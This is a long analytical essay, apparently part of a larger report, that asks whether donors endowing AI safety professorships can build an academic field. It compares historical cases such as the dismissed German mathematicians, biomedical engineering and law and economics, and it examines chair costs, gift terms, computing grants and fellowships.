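Counting courses labelled as AI safety can overstate how much teaching has changed. The Stanford centre lists 13 courses in what it calls a comprehensive portfolio of AI safety teaching, but only two have "AI safety" in their titles. Others include navigation for autonomous systems, feedback control and state estimation (working out a machine's position or speed from imperfect sensor readings). These subjects matter for the safety of aircraft and robots, but engineers taught them long before anyone funded AI safety professors.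 The list comes from a document the centre wrote to attract corporate members, who pay $50,000 to $300,000 a year, so it had a reason to define safety broadly.

Appointments are the strongest evidence so far. MIT gave Hadfield-Menell a professorship, which is a much larger commitment than a course, after he spent much of his doctorate on AI safety. The appointments of Fisac and Bajcsy are weaker evidence, because Princeton and Carnegie Mellon would probably have wanted roboticists anyway.

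## Has funding professors built a field before?

Donors have been funding AI safety professors for about ten years, too short a time to see whether a lasting field develops. Evidence over longer periods comes from economists, who have measured what happens to students when universities lose professors, and from historians, who have followed fields in which donors spent heavily on university posts decades ago.

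### When Germany dismissed its mathematicians

Good students seek out good professors, so a famous professor's students would probably have done fairly well anywhere. To measure what the professor contributed, a researcher needs cases where professors left for reasons unrelated to their students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses one from Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors (18.3 per cent) had lost their posts.

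The losses were uneven. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin lost five of 13, but 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Most vacancies stayed open for years, partly because the authorities didn't want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary.

Waldinger used records of 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' careers changed in departments that lost professors with changes over the same years in departments that lost none. He scored professors by the citations to their articles from 1925 to 1932, and measured the damage to each department by the change in its average score. Losing a professor who scored below the average raised it, and the average rose in ten of the 18 departments with dismissals.

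The table below gives his estimates of what students gained when this average was one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers is spread.)

| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24.1 per cent | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7 per cent | 10 percentage points |
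| Received at least one citation | 29.9 per cent | 16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These effects are large. A difference of 10 percentage points among the 30 graduates in the worked example would mean three more professors, on top of the three or four expected at the average rate for computer science. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) adds that the dismissals did most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors were highly cited. A donor should therefore care a great deal about who gets the post.

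Waldinger's main assumption is that the two groups of departments would have followed similar paths without the dismissals. He presents evidence that they did so before 1933, but nobody can check whether they would have continued to. Part of the effect may also come from the disruption of losing a supervisor halfway through a doctorate.

For a safety donor, the more serious limitation is that everyone in Waldinger's records had already chosen mathematics and finished a doctorate in it. His results show how much professors improve the careers of students already in a field, so they can't help us estimate *c*, the share of a lab's safety researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field.

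In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger also studied the scientists who remained in Germany. He found that the quality of a professor's local colleagues had no effect on the professor's output, although the quality of co-authors mattered a lot. This is a reason to doubt that one safety professor would influence a whole department, but a safety professor might still change what colleagues work on without making them more productive.

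### When AI professors left for companies

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) used LinkedIn to find 211 AI professors at North American universities who chose to join a company or found a start-up between 2004 and 2018, 70 of whom kept a university post. They also counted the people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. They then checked whether a university produced fewer founders than usual after losing professors, allowing for changes that affected every university in the same year.

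The clearest results concern tenured professors who left four to six years before a student graduated. When the yearly share of tenured AI professors leaving in that period was 1.2 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the graduating class had nearly 5 per cent fewer AI founders. Those founders raised about 20 per cent, or $1.66 million, less early funding.

The average university in the sample had about seven AI professors, so if one tenured professor leaves during a three-year period, the university loses on average 4.8 per cent of its AI professors a year, which is four standard deviations. If the effect grows in proportion, each of the three classes that graduate four to six years later produces about a fifth fewer AI founders. The average university produced two AI founders every three years, so the total loss is about 0.4 founders. The study doesn't cover any effect on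 later classes.

Gofman and Jin used founders of other information technology start-ups from the same universities as a comparison group. The professors' departures had no measurable effect on these founders, which makes it less likely that a general decline at the university explains the results. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect on the number of AI founders either, perhaps because those students had already learned from the professors. But these later departures did reduce funding by 17 per cent, which Gofman and Jin attribute to master's students, whose programmes are so short that they too would have missed the professor.

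The study addresses who enters a field more directly than Waldinger's does. Affected universities still attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious fellowships as before, but fewer of their graduates founded AI companies. This suggests that a professor's presence can change the careers talented students choose. The effect was strong for people with master's degrees and doctorates and unclear for those with only a bachelor's degree. This is weak evidence against the idea that a professor's undergraduate lectures matter as much as the lab, because bachelor's graduates made up only a quarter of the founders and a small effect on them would be hard to detect.

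The main weakness is that the professors' departures weren't random. Companies might have recruited hard at certain universities, hiring the professors first and the graduates later, and graduates with good job offers have less reason to start companies. Gofman and Jin think this is unlikely because recruiters wouldn't need four to six years to discover the students. Founding a company is also a poor proxy for becoming a researcher. A graduate who didn't found an AI start-up may have joined an AI laboratory, which a safety donor would count as a success.

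These figures come from a 2022 draft. In the published version (*Journal of Finance*, 2024), Gofman and Jin report the same pattern, with significant effects for tenured professors, deep-learning professors and professors at top universities.

Both studies measure what students lose when a professor leaves, which may not equal what they gain when a donor funds a new one. Departments lose established people with labs and reputations, while a new donor-funded post often goes to someone at the start of their career. Gofman and Jin found no measurable effect when untenured professors left, although some of them may have left because they were about to be denied tenure.

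### Biomedical engineering

The Whitaker Foundation's funding of biomedical engineering was one of the largest attempts to build an academic field. In 1991 the foundation decided to spend everything it had on the field and close in 2006, according to *BME 2.0*. Its yearly spending rose from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed Into Existence*, an admiring account from an association of donors, puts the total for the field at more than $700 million. That is about forty times what Open Philanthropy has given CHAI, even before adjusting for inflation.

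Much of this money paid for new posts. Boston University (2001) announced a five-year, $14 million award and promised to add $18 million of its own. It planned to hire a dozen professors and pay for fellowships and new laboratories. Johns Hopkins received $17 million in 1998, which let it hire ten professors and put up a building, according to the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*. The foundation also gave research grants to nearly 1,500 early-career academics.

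By 2006 there were almost 75 biomedical engineering departments, nearly three times as many as ten years earlier. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* credits the foundation with spurring 30 of them. That implies about 50 new departments, at least 20 of which are not among the 30. Some universities may have copied their rivals. Others would probably have opened a department anyway, and if so, the same may be true of some of the 30. The field also wasn't new, since American universities had accredited programmes in it by the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Regulation and Certification of (Bio)Medical Engineers*.

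New departments also ease the shortage of academic posts, which a single professorship can't do. If each of the 50 new departments had ten professors, they would have provided 500 posts. The field's graduates could fill those posts without competing with people from other specialties, whereas AI safety has no departments of its own.

It's less clear how soon the foundation's own students mattered. A doctoral student who started in 1992 and took six years would have graduated in 1998, only eight years before the foundation closed. The departments that opened in the 1990s must therefore have hired mostly people who had trained before the large grants began, many of them probably in other kinds of engineering. In its early years, the foundation probably did more to draw existing academics into the field than to produce new ones.

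The field didn't shrink after the donor left, though scientists had worried in 2006 that it would. By 2018 the United States had 118 undergraduate programmes, according to *Regulation and Certification of (Bio)Medical Engineers*. (A programme isn't always a department, so this number can't be compared directly with 75.) Government money helped. Congress created a national institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering in December 2000, nine years after the foundation made its decision, and *BME 2.0* says the foundation's influence probably led to the institute's creation.

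### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to study legal rules, for example by asking how a bankruptcy law changes what lenders do. Muehlhauser's account relies mainly on Steven Teles's history *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, where a conservative fund paid to bring in one of the field's founders. Henry Manne, a legal scholar and skilled fundraiser, then set up the field's first law school centre in Miami, ran courses lasting several weeks for law professors and judges, and organised fellowships for economists who wanted law degrees.

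Manne's centre inspired the John M. Olin Foundation to fund law and economics programmes at leading law schools, starting in the early 1980s. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programmes followed at Pennsylvania, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Teles considers law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years.

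The sums were small. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, or a little over $9 million in 2017 dollars. Over those five years, that averages about $81,000 per year for each of 11 law schools. Even in the 1980s that wouldn't have paid for many professors, so the schools probably paid most of the salaries. But Olin remained the leading donor for more than another decade, so its total spending was certainly higher.

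The money had such a large effect partly because the subject was good for professors' careers. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that "doing great work was easy" because nobody had yet applied simple economic ideas to most areas of law. He said he got tenure for pointing out, in bankruptcy law, that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Young academics therefore had a career reason to join, whether or not they cared about the donors' aims. AI safety also has unexplored problems, but young professors have plenty of ways to publish quickly in the rest of AI.

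The results came at very different speeds. Sixteen of the 33 Olin fellows took academic jobs, mostly in law schools, a far higher share than the one in eight computer science graduates who become professors, though the fellows were a small, carefully chosen group. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one of Manne's courses, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, who later served on the Supreme Court. The judges already held influential jobs, so Manne didn't have to wait for them to be promoted. The academic field took about forty years to grow from its beginnings in Chicago into a mainstream part of legal scholarship. Olin's money arrived near the end of that period, when there were already professors worth funding.

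### How sure was Muehlhauser?

Muehlhauser concludes that a long list of methods "often work", including professorships, centres, workshops, conferences, fellowships and courses. Donors usually paid for several of these at once, so even if a field clearly grew because of philanthropy, we can't tell from his cases how much the professorships contributed, or whether fellowships and conferences would have been enough.

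He planned to spend less than ten hours studying the conservative legal movement, and relied on Teles's account because other sources seemed to agree with it. He thought his summary of bioethics, the case he knew best, "might be substantially wrong", and that his impressions of the other fields were more likely to be mistaken.

The bioethics case is still useful because it shows when universities changed what they taught. Of 94 American medical schools that answered a survey in 1972, none required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent required one. Muehlhauser estimates that donors and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. Some of it went to the Hastings Center, a research institute, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University. Within three years of opening in 1971, the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time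 scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential works, including a textbook that many medical schools adopted.

That is much faster than anything safety professors have achieved so far. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the donors, but also that they "got lucky". Doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, while new treatments and research scandals forced courts and government commissions to look for experts. When medical schools started to require ethics courses, bioethicists had textbooks ready. AI safety could get a similar opening if governments suddenly need independent experts. Donors can't arrange that, but they can prepare for it, because universities that already employ such experts would be well placed to supply them.

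### Where are the failures?

These fields are well known because they succeeded. Failed attempts to build an academic field are rarely written about. For example, a donor may pay for a chair, but when its holder retires, the university appoints somebody in another specialty.

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology shows how a record of successes can mislead. Warren Weaver took over the foundation's natural sciences division in 1932, and under him it spent about 80 per cent of its budget on the subject for some two decades. *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), an essay in praise of Weaver, reports that 15 of the 18 Nobel prizes given for molecular biology by 1965 went to people the foundation had supported, on average about twenty years earlier. That record is impressive, but we can't tell from it how many scientists the foundation supported without any notable result,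 or how many of the 15 would have won without its help. The division also backed a subject that turned out to contain one of the century's great discoveries. We would probably never hear of a foundation that showed the same patience with a less fruitful subject.

Muehlhauser looked at two fields that grew slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build objects atom by atom. Philanthropists sustained both fields for decades, but he doesn't describe them paying for university posts in either, so these cases can't show that funding professorships fails to build a field.

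If anything, the histories of these two fields offer weak support for funding professorships. Advocates of both fields courted the public before doing much technical work, and dismissed scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists then tried to keep them out of professional societies and away from research money. An AI safety professor in a computer science department, who publishes at the same conferences as everyone else, is less likely to provoke this reaction. But Muehlhauser was very unsure that hostility had held the two fields back. Many scientists doubted that either idea could work, and that may be the whole explanation.

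The conservative legal movement offers a fairer comparison. While law and economics was spreading through universities, conservative donors also spent millions of dollars on law firms that fought cases for the public interest as they saw it. The first firms achieved little. They were organised by region, depended on local businesses, and mostly reacted to what liberal groups did. After a critical report in 1980, donors changed their approach, and firms founded around 1990 did much better. Donors with similar aims, in the same country and years, had more success in universities than in the courts. But the firms had a different job, so this doesn't prove that professorships were the better investment.

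Nobody seems to have done a proper test, which would mean listing every subject in which foundations paid for professorships in, say, the 1980s and counting how many were thriving thirty years later.

### Did these fields have more time and less competition?

| Field | Main donors | Known spending | Period | Sign of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical engineering | Whitaker Foundation | More than $700 million | Mostly 1991–2006 | About 25 departments became almost 75 in ten years |
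| Law and economics | Olin and other conservative foundations | At least $4.45 million in 1985–89 | Early 1980s to 1990s or later | Programmes at 11 leading law schools by 1989 |
| Bioethics | Kennedy and Rockefeller foundations, among others | $10 million to $20 million | Late 1960s to 1970s | Medical schools requiring an ethics course rose from none to 84 per cent in 12 years |
| Geriatric medicine | John A. Hartford Foundation | $451 million | Early 1980s to 2012 | Faster growth, but hard to say how much |

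All four fields had at least ten years of support, most had longer, and none faced a deadline. If biomedical engineering had taken another ten years to establish itself, patients would have waited longer for some treatments, but the field would still have been worth building. A safety professor's work, by contrast, may lose much of its value if AI transforms research before the professor's first students graduate.

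AI safety also has to compete with companies for its professors, and none of the four fields offers a good parallel. According to *Regulation and Certification of (Bio)Medical Engineers*, employers had no specific demand for biomedical engineers when the field grew up in universities, because companies could give the work to other kinds of engineers. Lawyers and doctors can earn more in private practice than in universities, but law firms and hospitals were unlikely to hire away a whole generation of scholars for their research.

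AI companies have hired professors away from universities. Gofman and Jin recorded only one departure in 2004, but 40 in 2018. The professors who left in 2018 accounted for an average of 19 per cent of citations to AI professors at their universities, so companies were taking some of the most influential people. Pay is an obvious reason. Ilya Sutskever, who had studied under the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, received more than $1.9 million from OpenAI in 2016, when it was still a nonprofit. Professors could also do well by starting companies, which raised an average of $23 million in less than two years. Even the Whitaker Foundation's budget wouldn't have been enough to match such pay for many professors.

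Law and economics may be a better model for a safety donor than biomedical engineering. Manne ran short economics courses for law professors who already had secure jobs, and some of them then changed what they studied. A safety donor could likewise persuade a machine learning professor to switch to safety, and the professor's existing students might start on safety problems within months. But the switch only helps if the professor keeps working on safety after the grant runs out. Manne's professors had a strong reason to continue because economic articles about law were easy to publish and could win them tenure.

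## What does a position cost, and are the new endowed AI chairs for safety?

A donor who persuades existing professors to switch to AI safety, as Manne did with law professors, doesn't have to pay their salaries. A new professorship costs millions of dollars, and how soon that money pays for research depends on whether the university invests it or spends it.

### What $10 million buys

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to endow a chair, and the university pays out 4.5 per cent of the fund, or $450,000, each year. If the fund doesn't grow, the chair receives $4.5 million over the first ten years, and the university still has the original $10 million. If the donor gives the same sum as a ten-year grant, the university can spend $1 million a year, or about $1.26 million if the unspent part earns 4.5 per cent, and has nothing left at the end. The endowment's total spending doesn't exceed the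 $10 million grant until year 23.

To compare what the two gifts pay for, we assume a professor costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, and a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year in fees, living allowance and overheads. These are round guesses for an American university. The Long-Term Future Fund gave one student in Britain $250,000, which comes to $62,500 a year if the doctorate takes four years.

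| Who pays the professor's salary? | Endowment, $450,000 a year | Ten-year grant, $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| The donor | 2 students, no computing | 6 students, $150,000 of computing |
| The university | 4 students, $50,000 of computing | 8 students, $200,000 of computing |

Once full, the lab in the worked example has ten students, whose costs alone would use up the whole ten-year grant. A professor who relies on the endowment for both salary and students can support only two students at a time. A lab of that size produces one graduate every two and a half years and, if *f* and *c* are both one half, one counterfactual researcher every ten years.

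If the donor pays the professor's salary, the ten-year grant funds 60 student-years, enough for 12 doctorates and three counterfactual researchers. The endowment takes 30 years to fund as many, because the first $250,000 it pays out each year goes to the professor's salary. It continues to fund students after that.

Fixed-term money has its own problems. A professor with a ten-year grant can't promise five years of support to anyone who starts after the beginning of year 6. Good candidates may also not want the job unless the university has agreed to take over the salary in year 11.

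### What donors have paid

The price of an endowed chair varies widely. SAP, a German software company, endowed an AI chair in California for $2 million, according to UC Irvine (2025). At 4.5 per cent, that yields $90,000 a year, slightly less than the assumed cost of one student. A donor gave £3 million for a chair at St Andrews, according to The Saint's *University Appoints AI Chair Following £3 Million Donation*, which would yield £135,000 a year if the university invested it all. Georgetown once received $5 million for a chair in technology, ethics and society, according to The Hoya's *GU Technology and Society Initiative Receives $10.5 Million Gift for Endowed Scholarship*. That yields $225,000 a year, slightly less than the professor's assumed salary.

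Gifts for groups of professors also give an indication of what a position costs. According to Observer, Bowdoin College is using $50 million from Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to fund ten posts, or at most $5 million each. The University of Chicago hopes to raise nearly $200 million for 20 scholars, or nearly $10 million each, though some of that money will support research and teaching more widely.

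At the lower prices, the university has to pay most of the professor's costs itself, so a $2 million chair is better understood as extra money for someone it already employs than as a new post.

### Do the new chairs require safety research?

The table below covers six recent gifts. "Permitted" means a safety researcher would fit the announced purpose, and "not mentioned" means the gift was announced for some other purpose. These labels are judgements based on public announcements, and the gift agreements may be stricter.

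| Gift | Sum | Announced | Purpose | Holder | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton Chair, Toronto | C$20 million | December 2025 | Fundamental AI research | None yet | Permitted |
| Bertrand Chair, Georgetown | $13.7 million | September 2025 | AI research and teaching, with an interest in ethics | None known | Permitted |
| Mansueto challenge, Chicago | $50 million towards nearly $200 million | April 2026 | 20 scholars who use AI in any discipline | None named | Not mentioned |
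| Ashall Professorship, Oxford | Not published | After 2023 | Foundations of AI | Michael Wooldridge | Permitted |
| Segal Professorship, Harvey Mudd | Not published | — | Teaching undergraduates to build and evaluate AI | None yet | Permitted |
| Center for AI Responsibility and Research, Binghamton | $30 million, plus $25 million from New York State | January 2026 | Tools, standards and training for trustworthy AI | A centre rather than a chair | Permitted |

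None of the six requires safety research, not even the Hinton Chair, although Geoffrey Hinton has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity. Google and the University of Toronto each gave half the money for it. The chair will support "curiosity-driven" work of the kind Hinton did, according to the university's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*. The university's job advertisement, *Associate Professor/Professor* (2026), covers artificial intelligence generally. Applications closed in September, and the new professor should start in July 2027.

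Georgetown's president wants the chair's holder to be a scholar with a strong technical background and a deep commitment to ethics, according to the university's *Announcing the Robert W. Bertrand Endowed Chair in Computer Science*. Lisa Singh, who heads the department, told The Hoya she hoped for someone who would work across disciplines on AI tools that improve people's lives. Either an alignment researcher or an expert on AI in hospitals could fit both descriptions. Georgetown planned to launch the chair this autumn but doesn't seem to have named a holder.

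The Segal Professorship comes closest to safety in its subject matter. Students will test AI systems for robustness and reliability, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship*. But Harvey Mudd teaches only undergraduates, so the professor won't have doctoral students there. Some undergraduates may go on to safety labs elsewhere, as Yocum did after MIT.

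Binghamton's main donor, the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda, comes closest to the funders' case for safety professors. He wants the centre to provide a "talent pipeline" as well as tools and standards, so that AI is secure, transparent and worthy of public confidence. *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (Bhrel, 2026) describes the centre's aim more broadly, as AI research for the public good. Both descriptions could cover work on preventing catastrophes, but also ordinary cybersecurity and product testing.

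Universities now receive far more money for general AI research than for safety research. Observer's list of large gifts includes $200 million for the University of Southern California, $100 million for Wisconsin–Madison and $40 million for South Florida. With the gifts to Bowdoin, Chicago and Binghamton, they total $470 million, nearly 27 times what Open Philanthropy has given CHAI. Southern California plans to recruit researchers in areas such as new medicines, cybersecurity and human creativity. Wisconsin plans 50 new posts and lists trust, fairness and privacy among its priorities. A few of these posts will probably go to people who work on AI safety, but the donors haven't asked for that.

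### Are any chairs named for AI safety?

Very few of the new endowed AI chairs are for safety. As of autumn 2026, the only professorship that clearly has "alignment" in its title is Gillian Hadfield's at Johns Hopkins, where she is Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance. Her post spans the schools of engineering and government, according to Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield*. She leads a group of computer scientists, cognitive scientists and legal scholars who want AI systems to understand and follow human norms. Johns Hopkins has Bloomberg Distinguished Professors in many subjects, so "AI Alignment and Governance" probably describes Hadfield's own work, and a successor may not have to work on the same subject.

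Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur, gave several million dollars to endow a related post at Cambridge, the Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*. Feinberg worries about "AI run amok", but also pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and solar flares, and a future holder could spend a whole career on any of them. In Germany, Coefficient Giving gave $1 million to Maksym Andriushchenko, who leads a research group named AI Safety and Alignment, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). He already had that job before the award, and it isn't an endowed chair.

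A chair with a general title can still fund safety research. Toronto appointed Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both well-known AI safety researchers, to five-year terms as Schwartz Reisman Chairs in Technology and Society. Two business leaders, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, funded the chairs with a 2019 gift. Both professors were working at the AI company Anthropic when they were appointed, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Their students may benefit from that connection, but like Steinhardt's students, they share their supervisor with another employer.

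So counting only the chairs with "safety" in their titles will miss some of the safety research that chairs support. The appointments also show that whether a chair supports safety research depends more on the selection committee than on the title.

### How much can a donor control?

Donors have the most influence when they choose which university to support, before they sign anything. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave C$2.45 million in 2018 for a Toronto chair in AI and "the Human". Its first holder, Brian Cantwell Smith, had taught him at Stanford in 1989, and their connection helped bring the gift to Toronto, according to The Varsity's *iSchool receives $2.45 million donation from LinkedIn co-founder* (2018). Feinberg likewise came to know the Cambridge centre through his friend Martin Rees, one of its founders. A donor who chooses a department because of one professor can be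 fairly confident about who will hold the chair first, but not about later appointments.

The effect on a permanent chair can be large. Suppose three people hold a chair for 20 years each. The first works on safety throughout, and each successor has a one in four chance of doing so. On average, the chair supports 30 years of safety research in its first 60, and half its income goes to other work.

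The gift may also replace money the university was already spending. The University of Oxford's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* says the endowment secures the post "in perpetuity", but Wooldridge, who holds it, was already a professor in the department. The University of Washington's *$10 million gift from Charles and Lisa Simonyi establishes AI@UW* (2025) says the new chair went to Noah Smith, who already held another named chair there. Georgia Tech gave a new AI chair to Mark Riedl, one of its own professors.

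Of seven AI-related chairs whose first holders are known, at least five went to people already at the university: these three, Smith's at Toronto and one in finance and AI at Penn State. The clear exception is Lars Kotthoff, who moved from Wyoming to St Andrews. These seven chairs aren't a representative sample, and it can be worth paying to keep a good professor.

Suppose a gift does replace some of the university's own money. A $10 million endowment pays $450,000 a year, of which $250,000 covers the salary of a safety professor the university already employed. The university can now spend its own $250,000 on anything. If it spends none of that on safety, the gift adds only $200,000 a year to safety research, and each extra dollar costs the donor $2.25.

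Some universities match donations for chairs. Oxford matched the Ashall gift from a fund set up for that purpose, and Toronto added C$10 million to Google's. If a university would otherwise have spent its match on a chair in another subject, a donor who gives $5 million can direct $10 million towards safety. This only helps if the chair is specifically for safety, because the match for a general AI chair may pay for a professor the university would have hired anyway.

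### Which safeguards are worth asking for?

The simplest way for a donor to direct a chair toward safety is a purpose clause, a sentence in the gift agreement that limits how the university may use the money. Limiting the chair to "artificial intelligence" excludes almost nobody in a modern computer science department, whereas "research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control" would narrow the search a great deal. But if the clause is too narrow, the university may struggle to fill the post or may find in 2050 that the problem no longer exists. A donor can reduce the risk of obsolescence by naming a second purpose for the money if the first no longer applies.

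A clause is easier to enforce when the university is choosing a professor than after the appointment, because tenured professors can change topic and most donors won't be checking twenty years later.

Term chairs let the university decide at regular intervals whether to keep the holder. The holder of the Hinton Chair will serve five years, renewable after a favourable review, and the Schwartz Reisman chairs also last five years. At the end of the term, a professor who has moved away from safety can lose the chair and its money but keep their job. But the university carries out the review, and it will probably judge the quality of the research rather than its relevance to AI safety unless the agreement requires it to consider both. A doctorate also takes about five years, so a professor who might lose the money at the next review has to be careful about taking new students.

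A chair's duties matter as well as its length. Noah Smith's five-year term at the University of Washington covers his role as its first vice provost for AI, according to the university's *Noah Smith named endowed chair and vice provost for artificial intelligence* (2025). That senior administrative job leaves less time for supervising students. The $10 million gift also pays for scholarships, computing and an AI governance committee, according to The Spokesman-Review.

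Expendable funds, which the university spends instead of investing, give the donor the most control. The donor can pay in yearly instalments and stop if the professor leaves or changes subject. XM, a trading company, is paying more than €1 million over ten years, or about €100,000 a year, for an AI chair in Cyprus, according to Cyprus Mail's *XM funds ten year artificial intelligence chair at University of Cyprus* (2026). An endowment would need to be about €2.2 million to provide the same yearly income. But the university has made no permanent commitment, so the post may end when the money runs out.

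Donors can also combine the two. Ken Kulju, a Penn State graduate, promised $3 million from his estate for a professorship, plus $250,000 over five years so that it could start immediately, according to Cropp's *New professorship to fuel research at the intersection of finance and AI* (2026).

A safety donor with $10 million could put half in an endowment and spend the other half over ten years. That provides $725,000 a year at first, enough under the assumptions above for a professor, four students and $75,000 of computing. From year 11, the endowment covers $225,000 of the professor's $250,000 salary, which makes it much easier for a university to promise a permanent job. This seems a better offer than a pure endowment for anyone who wants researchers within fifteen years, provided the university agrees in writing to create an additional post.

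### Computing is a separate problem

Even a well-funded professor may not be able to afford enough computing for the necessary experiments. In the first table, six students on the ten-year grant share $150,000 of computing a year, or $25,000 each. If renting one AI processor costs $3 an hour, each student could run one for slightly less than a full year. Krueger's students at Cambridge had about two processors each and found that too few.

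Nvidia, the leading maker of these processors, pledged much more on 14 October 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. The company will provide British researchers with computing worth $50 million a year for five years to work on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. At $3 an hour per processor, $50 million would keep about 1,900 processors running all year. If 200 researchers shared them, each would have nine or ten.

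That is far more than other recent support for safety researchers' computing. The UK government's Alignment Project has offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for experiments that academics couldn't normally afford. According to Observer, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, has donated $108.3 million of computing to universities and research institutes, but that donation is for science and AI research in general.

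Nvidia's pledge is also more explicit about safety than any of the six gifts in the table, but it hasn't settled who will benefit. Nvidia plans to give most of the computing to the wider British research community and some to Imperial College London, a lab led by Oxford and a lab led by University College London. It hasn't chosen the cloud companies or agreed terms with them yet. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reports that Imperial hasn't said which projects or departments will use its share.

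The pledge also serves Nvidia's business. Some of the research will use Nvidia's security software, and customers will buy more processors if they trust AI agents. The cloud companies Nvidia plans to pay are its commercial partners, so some of the money may return to it as sales. The University College London lab works on new open-source designs and easier ways to develop AI, which may or may not make agents safer. The computing is just as useful to a student who needs it, but the $250 million figure is Nvidia's own valuation of the gift and isn't equivalent to that amount in cash.

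If a British safety lab gets enough computing through Nvidia's pledge, its donor could spend $100,000 of the $150,000 computing budget on a seventh student. But students who start in autumn 2027 will finish in 2030 or 2031, about when Nvidia's five-year pledge ends, so later students will need another source of computing.

Donated computing can't be used to pay a student's living allowance or a professor's salary. So in its first few years, most of it will help people who already have places in labs, and it will bring new people into AI safety only where someone else funds their positions.

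## Would fellowships and short programmes train more people for the same money?

A donor who wants more AI safety researchers could fund doctoral students directly instead of a professor, or spend the same money on research programmes that last a few months, introductory courses and student groups. Coefficient Giving already spends heavily on options like these. Bergal (2026), who works on its capacity-building team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That is over eight times what the funder has given CHAI in ten years.

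The team's biggest grantees include MATS, the careers service 80,000 Hours, the online course provider BlueDot Impact, and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts several safety organisations. The team also supports the Centre for Effective Altruism, FAR AI's events and many university groups. Professors' labs aren't on Bergal's list, but Coefficient Giving has a separate team for technical research, so their absence doesn't mean the funder has stopped funding them.

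### Paying students instead of their professor

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) describes the closest test of funding students without their professors. The scheme's 2020 class of ten doctoral students in machine learning received about $2.3 million over five years, or about $230,000 each. More than 380 people applied. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. It then left the fellows to decide which research would be most valuable.

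A student on a fellowship can choose a safety problem for which their supervisor has no money, whereas students who rely on a supervisor's grant usually have to work on what the grant is for. Fellowships also spread a donor's money more widely than a professorship does, since the ten fellows studied at six universities. But each fellow still needed a supervisor. Jacob Steinhardt, whose Berkeley group Open Philanthropy had funded five months earlier, supervised two of them, Dan Hendrycks and Frances Ding.

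At least three of the ten went on to work on AI safety or teach it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Ethan Perez became a MATS mentor, and Peter Henderson is the Princeton professor who taught the AI safety seminar described earlier. The true number is probably higher, because several of the others were already studying how to understand AI systems or infer what people want. Open Philanthropy also chose people with different interests, including Cody Coleman, who worked on making machine learning cheaper, and Stanislav Fort, whose research included X-ray astrophysics.

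Henderson's career is encouraging for a donor who wants more professors. Open Philanthropy spent about $230,000 supporting Henderson, who now holds a post at Princeton that it didn't have to pay for.

The fellowship's effect is much harder to judge. The fellows already had places and supervisors when they won the award, so the money can't have brought them into doctoral study, though it may have changed what they worked on. Hendrycks was in his second year and already studying AI safety with Steinhardt. Gleave guesses that grants to individual doctoral students seldom change careers, which seems to fit Hendrycks well.

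Open Philanthropy spent about $291,000 per student on the 2019 class and $167,000 on the 2022 class, and the four classes from 2019 to 2022 averaged $226,000. At the $100,000 a year assumed earlier, five years of funding for an American doctoral student would cost $500,000. The fellowships probably cost much less partly because some fellows were already partway through their doctorates.

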